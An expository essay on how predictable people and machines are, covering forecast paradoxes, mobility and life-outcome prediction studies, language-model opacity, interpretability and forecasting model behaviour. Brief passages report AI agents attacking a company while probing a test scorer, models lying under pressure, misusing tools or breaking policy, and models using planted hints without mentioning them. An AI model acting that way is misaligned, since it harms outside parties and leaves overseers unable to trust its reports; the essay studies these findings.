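Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, used a fixed-point theorem to show that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. With a single vote share, announcing a forecast of 0 cannot produce a result below 0, and announcing 1 cannot produce a result above 1. If the result changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, it must equal the forecast at some point. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that in most cases where a public forecast of a social event defeats itself, at least one correct forecast exists.

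Scriven objected that voters' response to a forecast may jump at 50 per cent, because the forecast changes there from defeat to victory. Suppose that a candidate gets 45 per cent of the vote whenever pollsters put her above 50, and 55 per cent otherwise. Then every forecast they announce is false. Rounding to whole votes can also make every exact forecast false, even when the formula has no jump. If 1,001 people vote and the earlier formula is rounded to the nearest vote, announcing 500 votes for the candidate gives her 501, while announcing 501 gives her 500. No exact count comes true, and each of these two announcements names the wrong winner, though a forecast of "about half" would still be correct.

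Economic forecasts can also fail for other reasons. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a model of a whole economy under uncertainty may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecast is based on a very narrow class of data.

Scriven thought that a contrary person could defeat forecasts of her average behaviour as easily as forecasts of a single choice. If the forecaster announces that she will order soup r per cent of the time, she can order it (100 − r) per cent of the time. This rule fails if he announces 50 per cent, because she then does what he forecast. To defeat every announcement, she needs a rule with a jump, such as always ordering soup when he announces 50 per cent or less and never ordering it when he announces more.

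### A contrary lamp

A single relay could make a lamp do the opposite of what is forecast, as the diner does. The forecaster announces his forecast by setting a switch to "on" or "off", and the relay puts the lamp in the other state. Oldenquist (1967), in *Self-Prediction*, described a machine of this kind that takes its forecasts on punched cards, and noted that nobody would claim it has free will. He concluded that this kind of failed forecast shows "no peculiarity of human or even of sentient beings".

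The lamp defeats announced forecasts more reliably than the diner, who may get tired or forget what the forecaster said. It could pass Scriven's head-turning test for ten thousand rounds. But anyone who looks at the switch and keeps the forecast private can predict the lamp perfectly. The program in Turing's proof defeats its forecaster in much the same way as the lamp.

By MacKay's test, the lamp's behaviour would count as voluntary, since no forecast stays correct once someone has fed it to the lamp. He could answer that a lamp can't believe or reject anything, so nobody can really offer it a forecast. That is reasonable, but it distinguishes the chooser from the lamp by belief rather than by the failure of the forecast, which is the same in both cases.

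Unlike the lamp, the diner can also work out a forecast that nobody has announced. A computer connected to the lamp's switch could do the same if it had the forecaster's information and enough time. Scriven wrote that the desire to defy forecasts is "a simple matter to program". Lewis and Richardson noted that his argument would apply to a suitable robot, and their reply to it also applies to the robot.

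A more important difference is that the diner can recognise many things as a forecast, while the lamp responds only to its switch. Scriven imagined someone who smirks and claims to know whether a man will marry his girlfriend. The man may defy this forecast without hearing what it is. The driver had to work out what the agent believed about his future from a rejected application alone. Unlike the lamp, both men can represent another person's view of them and act on it.

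The diner can also stop defying the forecaster when doing so would harm her too much. Suppose the soup contains nuts, and she is severely allergic to them. She now values it at −50, so an extra 5 for surprising the forecaster no longer makes it worth ordering. The lamp would go on doing the opposite of each forecast even if lighting up would set fire to the building. Engineers could build a machine that took such harm into account. It would be more like the diner than the lamp is and, like her in this case, easier to predict. A forecaster who knows about her allergy can tell her that she will order the salad, and he will be right, although she is still the one choosing it.

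## How well people can be predicted: the measurements

Researchers have measured how well they can predict real people. They can use phone records to predict fairly reliably where most people will be in an hour. But the best methods tried so far are hardly better than guessing at predicting which families will be evicted. The people in these studies did not hear the forecasts, so they had no chance to defy them.

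A percentage of correct forecasts means little until we know how well a very simple method would have done. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can predict every morning that it will not snow in Cairo and nearly always be right.

### Where people will be in an hour

The best-known figure, 93 per cent, comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, a study of mobile phone users by Song and three colleagues (2010). It covers only people's movements, although Northeastern University headlined its press release *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). No forecast achieved that figure.

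The team started with three months of billing records for 50,000 people who used their phones at least once every two hours on average. Each record showed the nearest phone tower, which placed the person within an area of about 3 square kilometres. A typical person's records had no location for about 70 per cent of hours. The team estimated the effect of these gaps and dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps.

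The researchers then calculated each person's entropy, the average number of bits of new information in an hourly location. Someone who is equally likely to be at any of 64 places has an entropy of log₂ 64, or 6 bits. Once the team allowed for people's habits and the order of their visits, the typical figure was only 0.8 bits. That is about as uncertain as a choice among 2^0.8, or 1.74, places. A theorem called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on forecasting. If a person has entropy S and moves among N places, the highest success rate Π that any method could reach satisfies

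S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether a forecast will be right. The last term accounts for the uncertainty about where the person is when the forecast is wrong. With S = 0.8 and N = 64, Π is about 0.93.

This ceiling varied little from person to person. Nobody's was below 80 per cent, and people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as people who stayed within about ten. Song and colleagues wrote that making actual forecasts was beyond their goals. The closest they came was to guess that a person would be wherever they had most often been at that hour of the week. This guess was right about 70 per cent of the time, rising to 90 per cent at night and dipping around lunch and the journey home. Random guessing would have been right 1.6 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent slightly overstates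 how well the method would forecast, because they used the same sightings to choose each place and to test the choice.

Much of this success comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used location data from the phones of 604 participants in a Copenhagen study, mostly students. With one-hour steps and areas about as large as Song's, the rule "she will be where she is now" was right 88.3 per cent of the time, and the ceiling was 95.5 per cent. When they instead predicted where each person would go next once she moved, the ceiling fell to 71.1 per cent. A rule that named the place she had most often gone to from her present one was right only 39.8 per cent of the time. People who chose among more places were harder to predict, and extroverts were very slightly harder to predict.

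### Forecasts that beat the ceiling

The ceiling is only an estimate, and some forecasts have exceeded it, which would be impossible if it were exact. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility* put it at 88 per cent for 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire, then tested forecasts based on the places each person had just visited. These were right 87 per cent of the time for people whose pattern of movement was stable, and 95 per cent of the time for people whose pattern changed over time.

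No forecast can beat the true limit on predictability. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) attributes the forecasts that beat the calculated limit to people whose patterns changed, since the calculation assumes stable patterns. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) identifies a further problem. Researchers usually estimate entropy with a compression algorithm, which tends to overestimate it when the record is short. This makes the calculated limit too low.

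Other corrections lower the figure. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites a study that counted only the places a person could reach next and estimated predictability at 81 to 85 per cent. It also cites an estimate of 85 per cent for people in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, when one might have expected their habits to collapse.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *BER-PEF*, point out that nobody can observe the true limit of predictability in real data, so estimates can't be checked against it directly. Instead, they disturb the records by increasing amounts and see whether the estimated limit falls as it should. They also stress that the limit depends on what the forecaster predicts, what information she has and how she represents it. No single percentage can therefore describe how predictable human movement is, let alone human behaviour.

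### Left or right

Habits explain the success with phone users, so a harder test would use a choice that habit does not settle. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) tested such a choice. Volunteers in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A letter on a screen changed every half-second, and the volunteers reported which letter they had seen when they decided. The researchers trained a program to recognise the brain activity that preceded each kind of press. Activity at the very front of the brain carried information about the choice seven seconds before the volunteers reported making it. The real lead may have been as long as ten seconds, because the scanner measures changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of nerve cells.

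*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that the forecasts were right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time supplies about 0.03 bits of information, out of the one bit needed to know for certain which of two equally likely buttons someone will press.

A coin may also be the wrong comparison. People who try to choose at random between two options switch too often, about 60 per cent of the time. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes*, describe a repeat of the button task in which a program given only the previous press predicted the next one with 64.1 per cent accuracy. They suspect that the scanner may have picked up traces of the previous choice. Soon and colleagues had reported checks that no information carried over from one trial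 to the next, so the early brain signal may still be genuine. Even so, it seems to predict the next press no better than the previous press does.

Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with finer scans of twelve students, one of whom they later excluded, and again found predictive patterns. They had selected students who pressed neither button more than twice as often as the other. A student at that limit would press one button two-thirds of the time, so always guessing that button would predict the student's choices more accurately than the scans did.

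These experiments also tested a choice that had nothing at stake and that people were told not to plan, unlike most decisions that matter. An early signal does not show that the decision was already final. In a press release on the idw science news service, the 2008 study's team cautioned that it had not ruled out free will, because people might still be able to reverse a decision their brains had prepared.

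### Six years ahead

In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict things that matter a great deal to the people concerned. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, ran it as a competition. It drew on a long-term study of children born in large American cities around 2000. For 4,242 families, the competing teams received 12,942 variables from the child's birth to age nine, including interviews, test results and observations of the home. For half the families they also received six outcomes at age fifteen:

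- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- material hardship in the household
- eviction
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training

The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams made valid entries.

The organisers scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (sum of its squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

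Perfect forecasts score 1, and forecasts no better than predicting the average score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The exact grades score was 0.19, which means the winning method's typical error was only 10 per cent smaller than the error from predicting the average (√(1 − 0.19) = 0.9).

Complex methods improved the predictions very little. The organisers had built a simple model from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. The teams' forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and every team did badly on mostly the same families.

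The score for eviction shows how much depends on the choice of measure. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted, and warns that differences in how common outcomes are make R² hard to compare across them. At that rate, a forecaster who says that no family will be evicted is right 94 per cent of the time. But her R² is 1 − 0.06/(0.06 × 0.94), or about −0.06, which is slightly worse than if she had given every family a 6 per cent chance of eviction.

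For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to learn why the forecasts had failed. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to this and his grades recovered. A girl called Bella began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Another girl, Hennessey, had said at nine that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer on the form, but the relationship described in the interview was worse than that answer could convey.

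Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = variation among people with identical data + error in estimating those people's average.

They call the first part irreducible, because no better method can remove it while the data stay the same. The second part, learning error, comes from having too few cases or a poor method. Asking more questions may reduce the first part but increase the second. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. No team could find enough children exactly like Charles to work out how such children usually do.

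"Irreducible" is slightly misleading here, because it means irreducible given these questions, asked by age nine. Anyone who lived in Charles's house that term could have made a better forecast.

### Experiments and interviews

Researchers have since begun to forecast people's choices with language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published the best-known example, Centaur, in *Nature* in 2025. They took an existing language model and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. They then tested it on participants whose records they had held back. The geometric mean of the probabilities Centaur gave to these people's choices was about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists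 had built for particular tasks.

Centaur also receives a participant's earlier choices in the experiment before it forecasts the next one. In 2025, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that when Centaur ran through tasks without a real person's choices to follow, its behaviour drifted away from that of people. This suggests that its predictive success depends on frequently being given the person's latest choices. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues showed that Centaur could repeat 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. That is a serious problem for Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less here because, like a tide table, a model can predict something without working the same way.

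In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict particular people's answers to a long questionnaire on social attitudes. They collected two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, gave the model each transcript, and had it answer as that person would. The participants also filled in the questionnaire themselves, then again two weeks later. The model matched about 69 per cent of a person's answers, while people matched their own earlier answers only 81 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 85 per cent that most reports quote. By the same measure, a model given only basic facts such as age, sex and political leaning scored 71 per cent, so the interviews improved the predictions.

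It is fair to allow for people's inconsistency, but a forecaster could score higher than 81 per cent. Suppose a woman says yes to some question with probability 0.9 each time she is asked. Two of her answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of the time, while a friend who always predicts "yes" will be right 90 per cent of the time. Her earlier answer is a worse predictor because it is sometimes a slip. If most questions were like this one, the best possible score would be nearer 90 per cent, and the model's 69 per cent would be about 77 per cent of that.

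Later results have been weaker. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to earlier surveys and tested the twins in 19 new studies. The average correlation between twin and person was about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4 per cent (0.2²) of the variation among people. That is close to the poorer results in the Fragile Families Challenge.

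### Why the figures differ so much

A phone record contains hundreds of observations of one person's location, so a forecaster can learn her habits from her own past. But a family may be evicted once or never, so the forecaster has to learn about eviction from other families, and can compare them with this one only on the characteristics that someone chose to record.

A longer wait also leaves more time for events that change the outcome. Suppose each child has a 1 per cent chance per month of an event that affects their schooling, such as a death in the family. On a given day, about one child in 3,000 will have such an event. Over the six years between the last data and the outcome, about half will (1 − 0.99^72). Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect that forecasts over a single day could be much more accurate than theirs.

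As with coin tosses, totals are easier to forecast than single cases. If 6 per cent of families are evicted, and each eviction is independent of the others, then the number evicted among 1,000 families will fall between about 45 and 75 about 95 per cent of the time. A housing office could budget for that range without being able to predict which families will be evicted.

A phone company can predict where a customer will be at three in the morning without knowing what she thinks or wants, much as we can predict the alarm clock in the motel room without knowing how it works. Charles is the reverse case, because his grades make sense once we hear about the basement, yet 160 teams with thousands of facts about his childhood failed to predict them.

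### People who are never finished

In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) argues that better data would not close the gap, because predicting complex behaviour "with precision is impossible in principle". She draws on the philosopher Paul Cilliers, who held that a complex system is open to its surroundings and that its parts interact too richly for any simpler description to capture it. Every model has to leave something out, and small causes can have large effects, so nobody can be sure beforehand that the omitted part doesn't matter. She also draws on the cognitive scientists Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo, who think people make sense of the world by acting in it and with one another, so what a person will do partly takes shape during the encounter. A person is therefore always still developing, and no set of facts about her, however large, could settle who she is.

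High scores like those for phone users do not refute Birhane's claim that nobody can predict people *with precision*, because a forecast can place someone within 3 square kilometres without showing why she is there. The low scores for life outcomes do not support her claim either, because they reflect the limits of one survey and not of every possible forecaster. Interviews with the families turned up ordinary causes that the survey had missed or that came after it had ended.

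The finding closest to her argument comes from *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, which followed more than 400 people. It identifies places that a person has never visited before, or visits only once, as a key limit on forecasts of where that person will go. A method that chooses from a list of someone's past locations can't name a café she has never been to. The friend who invited her there could have named it, so the limit comes from the record and not necessarily from her, even though she seems to be going beyond that record.

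Something unfinished can still be predictable. A nine-year-old is still growing, but a doctor can often predict her adult height to within several centimetres. Cilliers's point about simpler descriptions would rule out short cuts, as computational irreducibility does, but not running a full copy of the system. Nobody can make such a copy of a person, and we cannot tell from any of the measurements whether a copy would always do what the person does.

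If openness and rich interaction made people unpredictable in principle, they would also make storms unpredictable in principle, since a storm exchanges heat and water with everything around it and is never finished either. Birhane therefore has to base the difference between people and storms on two claims she takes from Froese and Di Paolo, that things matter to people and that people work out together what those things mean. But a customer can care a great deal about getting home to her children, and her phone company can still predict where she will be at three in the morning.

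## Language models whose makers cannot say what they will do

The everyday contrast also implies that anyone who knows what a machine is for can predict what it will do. This is nearly true of many devices. A guest who has never looked inside a kettle can predict that it will boil the water and then switch itself off.

An engineer chose an element hot enough to boil the water and a switch that steam would trip, and somebody tested the result. The guest can therefore take Dennett's design stance and predict what the kettle will do from its function, without working through the physics. But that stance covers only the cases the engineer designed for, so the guest can't tell from the kettle's function what will happen if she switches it on empty. The engineer could probably tell her, because she chose each part for a reason.

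We can also predict less from a system's function when that function sets a goal but leaves the means open. *Unpredictability of AI* argued in 2019 that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are. It noted that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict only that it would try to win.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Knowing a machine's function is even less help in predicting its behaviour when engineers train that behaviour instead of writing it. A programmer who wants to filter out junk mail could write the rules herself. Or she could collect old messages, label the junk, and choose how to score the filter's mistakes. A training program would then find the rules by adjusting the filter's numbers until it makes as few mistakes as possible.

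Her filter adds w₁ to a message's total if it contains the word "prize" and w₂ if somebody sent it at night, and it bins any message with a total above 1. In her examples, all the junk contains "prize" and arrived at night, while the other messages have neither feature. Training could end with any of these settings:

| w₁ | w₂ | Junk in the examples | Other messages in the examples | New message, sent at night, without "prize" |
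|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2, binned | 0, kept | 0, kept |
| 0 | 2 | 2, binned | 0, kept | 2, binned |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6, binned | 0, kept | 0.8, kept |

All three filters have a perfect score and the same function, but one will discard a midnight message from the programmer's daughter. The programmer can find out which filter she has by reading two numbers.

The makers of a language model can't do that. Once the model has learned to continue text, they train it further to give answers that earn high scores from people or other programs. Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download, contains about 32 billion numbers. Reading them at one per second would take about a thousand years, and the reader would not find a number that means "sent at night", because the model's rules are usually spread over many numbers at once. Knowing the model's purpose helps little either, because "Answer people's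 questions helpfully" leaves open nearly everything one might want to predict.

### What the makers can see

Anyone who has the numbers that make up a language model can follow its arithmetic. A computer multiplies and adds them in a known order, and an engineer can print every intermediate result. She can even find out how the model will respond to a particular prompt by running a copy first. But the model is a black box, even to its makers, in the sense that the printout does not give them a reason for the response that they could apply to prompts they haven't tried.

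A copy may also give a different answer, because most systems choose their words partly by lot. The model gives each candidate for the next word (or part of a word) a score z, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p(word) = e^(z/T) ÷ the sum of e^(z/T) over all candidates.

T is a setting called the temperature. If the only candidates are "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1, the program picks "yes" 73 per cent of the time at T = 1, 88 per cent of the time at T = 0.5, and nearly always as T approaches 0. Small chances of picking a less likely word add up over a long reply. If the most likely word has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the program will pick it every time in only about 1 reply in 38,000. The exact wording is then almost impossible to predict, though every version may have the same gist.

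This variation is separate from the model's opacity, because an engineer can remove it by always taking the most likely word, without understanding any better why the model produces the words it does. The draws usually come from a much larger generator of the same kind as the one that multiplied by 21 and added 17, so anyone who knew its hidden number could repeat them.

### Explaining one answer

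Researchers have made some progress in finding the reasons for a model's answers in its arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to an answer.

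In one case, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". The trace suggested that it had both used a memorised short cut and worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To test this, the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento". In another case, the model had to write a second line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it began the line, and altering them changed how the line ended.

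The experiment with the capitals is good evidence because the explanation predicted what the intervention would do. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined. They compare themselves to biologists because a simple training procedure, like evolution, can produce very intricate results. Explaining the model's answer about Dallas does not tell an engineer what the same model will do with a medical question.

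### Forecasting the next answer

Forecasters may not need to explain how a language model works if they can learn to predict it by observing its behavior. Language models already help to forecast people's choices, and several studies have examined whether the models' own choices can be forecast.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to forecast the yes-or-no answers of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The participants saw a question, the model's answer and a related second question, then forecast the model's answer to the second. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time, or 63.4 per cent when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer. The gain, 14 correct forecasts in 700, could well be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their success also depended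 heavily on the second question. Without explanations, they were right 82 per cent of the time when it only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36 per cent of the time when it reversed an assumption in the first question, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Other language models have forecast more successfully. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Five models, including four of the 18, then forecast how each of the 18 would answer a similar question, in which usually no more than two details had changed. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the forecasts were right on average 64 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model they were about. With that model's explanation of its first answer, this rose to between 70 and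 82 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent, which removed about a third of the errors:

(82.05 − 72.5) ÷ (100 − 72.5) = 0.35.

Accuracy also depended on the forecaster. Without explanations, the weakest of the five forecasters was right 65 per cent of the time and the strongest 79 per cent, so the models seemed unpredictable partly because some forecasters were worse at predicting them.

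Random variation accounts for only some of the remaining errors. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated how well a forecaster would do if they always knew the model's most likely answer. Their figures imply that such a forecaster would be right about 94 per cent of the time, while the actual forecasts with explanations were right 81 per cent of the time.

Some explanations made forecasts worse. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had believed the explanation would have made the wrong forecast. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations were followed by a wrong forecast from every forecaster.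 *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds that a suitable prompt can make a model's explanations look more convincing without making them more faithful. This and the jump in confidence among Hong and Roth's volunteers are reasons to check forecasts against the model's answers instead of asking people whether they feel they understand the model.

### Asking the model itself

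A model might seem the best predictor of its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning, on nine sets of behaviour, including lying under pressure and misusing tools. In one set, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when a user disagreed. They then correlated several forecasts with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated.

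| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's statement about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast from its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model's forecast from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's forecast about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
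| The measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The best forecast used no input from the model. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their statements seem to come mainly from a general theory of how AI systems behave.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. The other models' behaviour predicted very well which exam subjects a model would do badly in (0.83), but was useless in one of the two tests of whether a model would break a policy while carrying out a task (−0.09). Models differ most in that kind of behaviour, so knowing about the particular model would help most there.

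Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped forecasters more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This may still be compatible with the results above, because an explanation of an answer just given may help with a nearly identical question even if the model can't describe how it behaves in general. The advantage was also small, probably around one percentage point of accuracy.

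Training can improve self-prediction. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for each option's features. The models' later reports of those weights correlated with the real ones at about 0.5. The models could not have worked out the weights from common sense, and other models could not guess them. Still, the models may have learned the weights as facts during training and recalled them without observing their own decisions. Researchers also disagree about a 2024 finding that models trained to predict their own behavior do so better than other models trained to predict that same behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that models are good at predicting any model similar to them, and each model is most similar to itself.

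*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that training models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers made them substantially better at it. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the trained model partly described how it had behaved before training.

Forecasters can also record a model's internal activity while it reads the prompt, much as the brain scanner recorded volunteers before they pressed a button. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes a method that uses this activity to forecast the activity during the answer, and from that the model's behaviour, before the first word appears. In all four groups of behaviour tested, this method was more accurate than predicting behaviour directly from the prompt activity, though some of the gains were small.

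All these studies test predictions, whereas Stokhof's test for a surprising act was whether others could make sense of it afterwards. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents unexpectedly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later explained the attack mainly by the agents' aim of understanding how the scorer in their test worked.

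### Reliance and trust

People may have to decide whether to depend on a model they can't fully predict. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that we can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On all the main accounts of trust, if I trust a friend to keep a secret, I am confident that she will, I think she can, and I am vulnerable if she doesn't. Ryan grants that AI can meet these conditions. For example, a passenger can be confident in a competent self-driving car and be hurt if it fails.

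Accounts of trust differ over motives. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trusting a friend to keep a secret only requires predicting that she will. The affective account adds that she acts out of good will towards me, and the normative account adds that she is committed to doing what she ought to do. If she tells the secret, I may feel betrayed as well as disappointed. Ryan thinks AI lacks the emotions that good will requires and can't be held responsible, so it meets only the rational account, which he thinks describes reliance rather than trust. He also worries that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who make and use it.

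Ryan discusses the opposing view of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who accepts that artefacts don't meet the usual conditions for trust but thinks they can still contribute to "quasi-trust" because they appear to us as something like another person. Ryan replies that such trust is misplaced. Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, goes further than Coeckelbergh and rejects the assumption that trust is reliability plus something machines lack. He thinks trust begins with empathy, which leads people to treat a robot or AI system as another being with a mind, or nearly one, and that it grows as they interact with the system over time.

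This may well describe how people come to trust a chatbot that talks fluently and remembers their problems, but it does not show that their trust is justified. People can feel empathy for a con artist and share a long history with him, and their trust would still be misplaced. Ryan's conclusion depends on his claims about emotions and responsibility. He was writing about systems built for limited tasks, and someone who thought a later system had good will could accept his definitions and reject his conclusion.

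Opacity does not settle this dispute, because people rely on opaque things such as the motel alarm clock and also trust friends whose minds are hidden from them. Even if Anthropic's researchers could one day print the full reason for every answer their model gives, on Ryan's account we would still only rely on the model, because the printout would not give it good will or make it answerable. If a scanner showed that a friend kept a secret because she cared about us, we would probably trust her more.

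Opacity matters more for how far people should rely on a system. A programmer who can read her filter's two numbers knows whether it will discard messages sent at night. If she can't read them, she can't work this out from a perfect record on daytime messages, so it would be sensible to check what the filter has discarded.

### A stricter standard for machines?

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues objected that people may be holding algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A customer who is refused a loan can't inspect the loan officer's brain. She can ask for his reasons, but he may be mistaken about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments, described by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons that had not caused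 their choices. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. The review also reports that when researchers planted hints to the answer in a prompt, language models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

The objection works against anyone who rejects a model merely because nobody can trace what caused each answer, since nobody can do that for a loan officer either. In reply, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have defended higher standards for algorithms in some situations. One good reason for higher standards is the number of people a decision-maker affects. Suppose that 5 of a bank's 500 loan officers are prejudiced against people who apply at night. About 1 per cent of those applicants will get a prejudiced officer, and they can try another one. If a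 single model with the same bias handles every application, the bias will affect all of those applicants, and applying again won't help.

Another reason is that people know a good deal from experience about how tiredness or a grudge affects a loan officer, and much less about what might skew a model's decisions. They can also test a model in ways they could never test him, such as by submitting the same application a thousand times with only the hour changed. This justifies demanding more testing of models, but it doesn't require anyone to understand all 32 billion numbers.

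The argument from scale also applies to people. If the bank let one officer decide every application, it should check her decisions much more closely than if 500 officers shared the work. Courts make a similar distinction when they require a judge to give written reasons for a ruling but let a juror vote without explaining herself.

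## Experiments on how people judge unpredictable robots

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) cites an earlier finding that when a computer won't do what they want, 79 per cent of people scold it and 73 per cent curse it. Few people scold a machine that works as expected, so people may treat unpredictability as a sign of mind, even if it is a poor one. Psychologists have tested this by changing how predictable a gadget or robot seems and asking people what kind of mind, if any, they think it has.

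### The wish to predict and control

Anthropomorphism is the habit of ascribing human characteristics, such as intentions and emotions, to things that are not human. In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three reasons why people do this more in some cases than in others. First, people know a great deal about human beings, and this knowledge comes to mind easily when a thing looks or moves like a person. Second, people want company, so lonely people tend to ascribe more human characteristics to their pets and gadgets. Third, people want to understand, predict and control what is around them, a desire psychologists call effectance motivation.

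Effectance motivation would lead people to anthropomorphize things that behave unpredictably. When a thing surprises its owner, she wants to know what it will do next. She has no good theory of how it works but a rich theory of people, so she asks what it wants. The psychologist Fritz Heider described something similar after making a film of moving geometrical shapes in the 1940s. He wrote that the events were chaos when seen only as movements, but formed a unified structure once viewers gave the shapes motives.

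### Clocky, Asimo and R1

Waytz and colleagues first asked students how often their computers gave them trouble. Among 49 students, those who had more trouble were more likely to say that their computer appeared to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). In a second group of 63, those who had more trouble were more likely to say that their computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (a correlation of 0.34). But the students with troublesome computers might also have been angrier or known less about computers, so in the next experiment the team kept the gadgets the same and changed only the descriptions.

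Thirty-two people each read about 30 gadgets, half described as predictable and half as unpredictable. Those who got the predictable description of Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal, read that its owner could program it either to run away or to jump on top of her when she pressed the snooze button. The others read that Clocky would do one or the other. Participants rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, emotions, and "intentions, free will, consciousness" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), with instructions to answer literally. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69.

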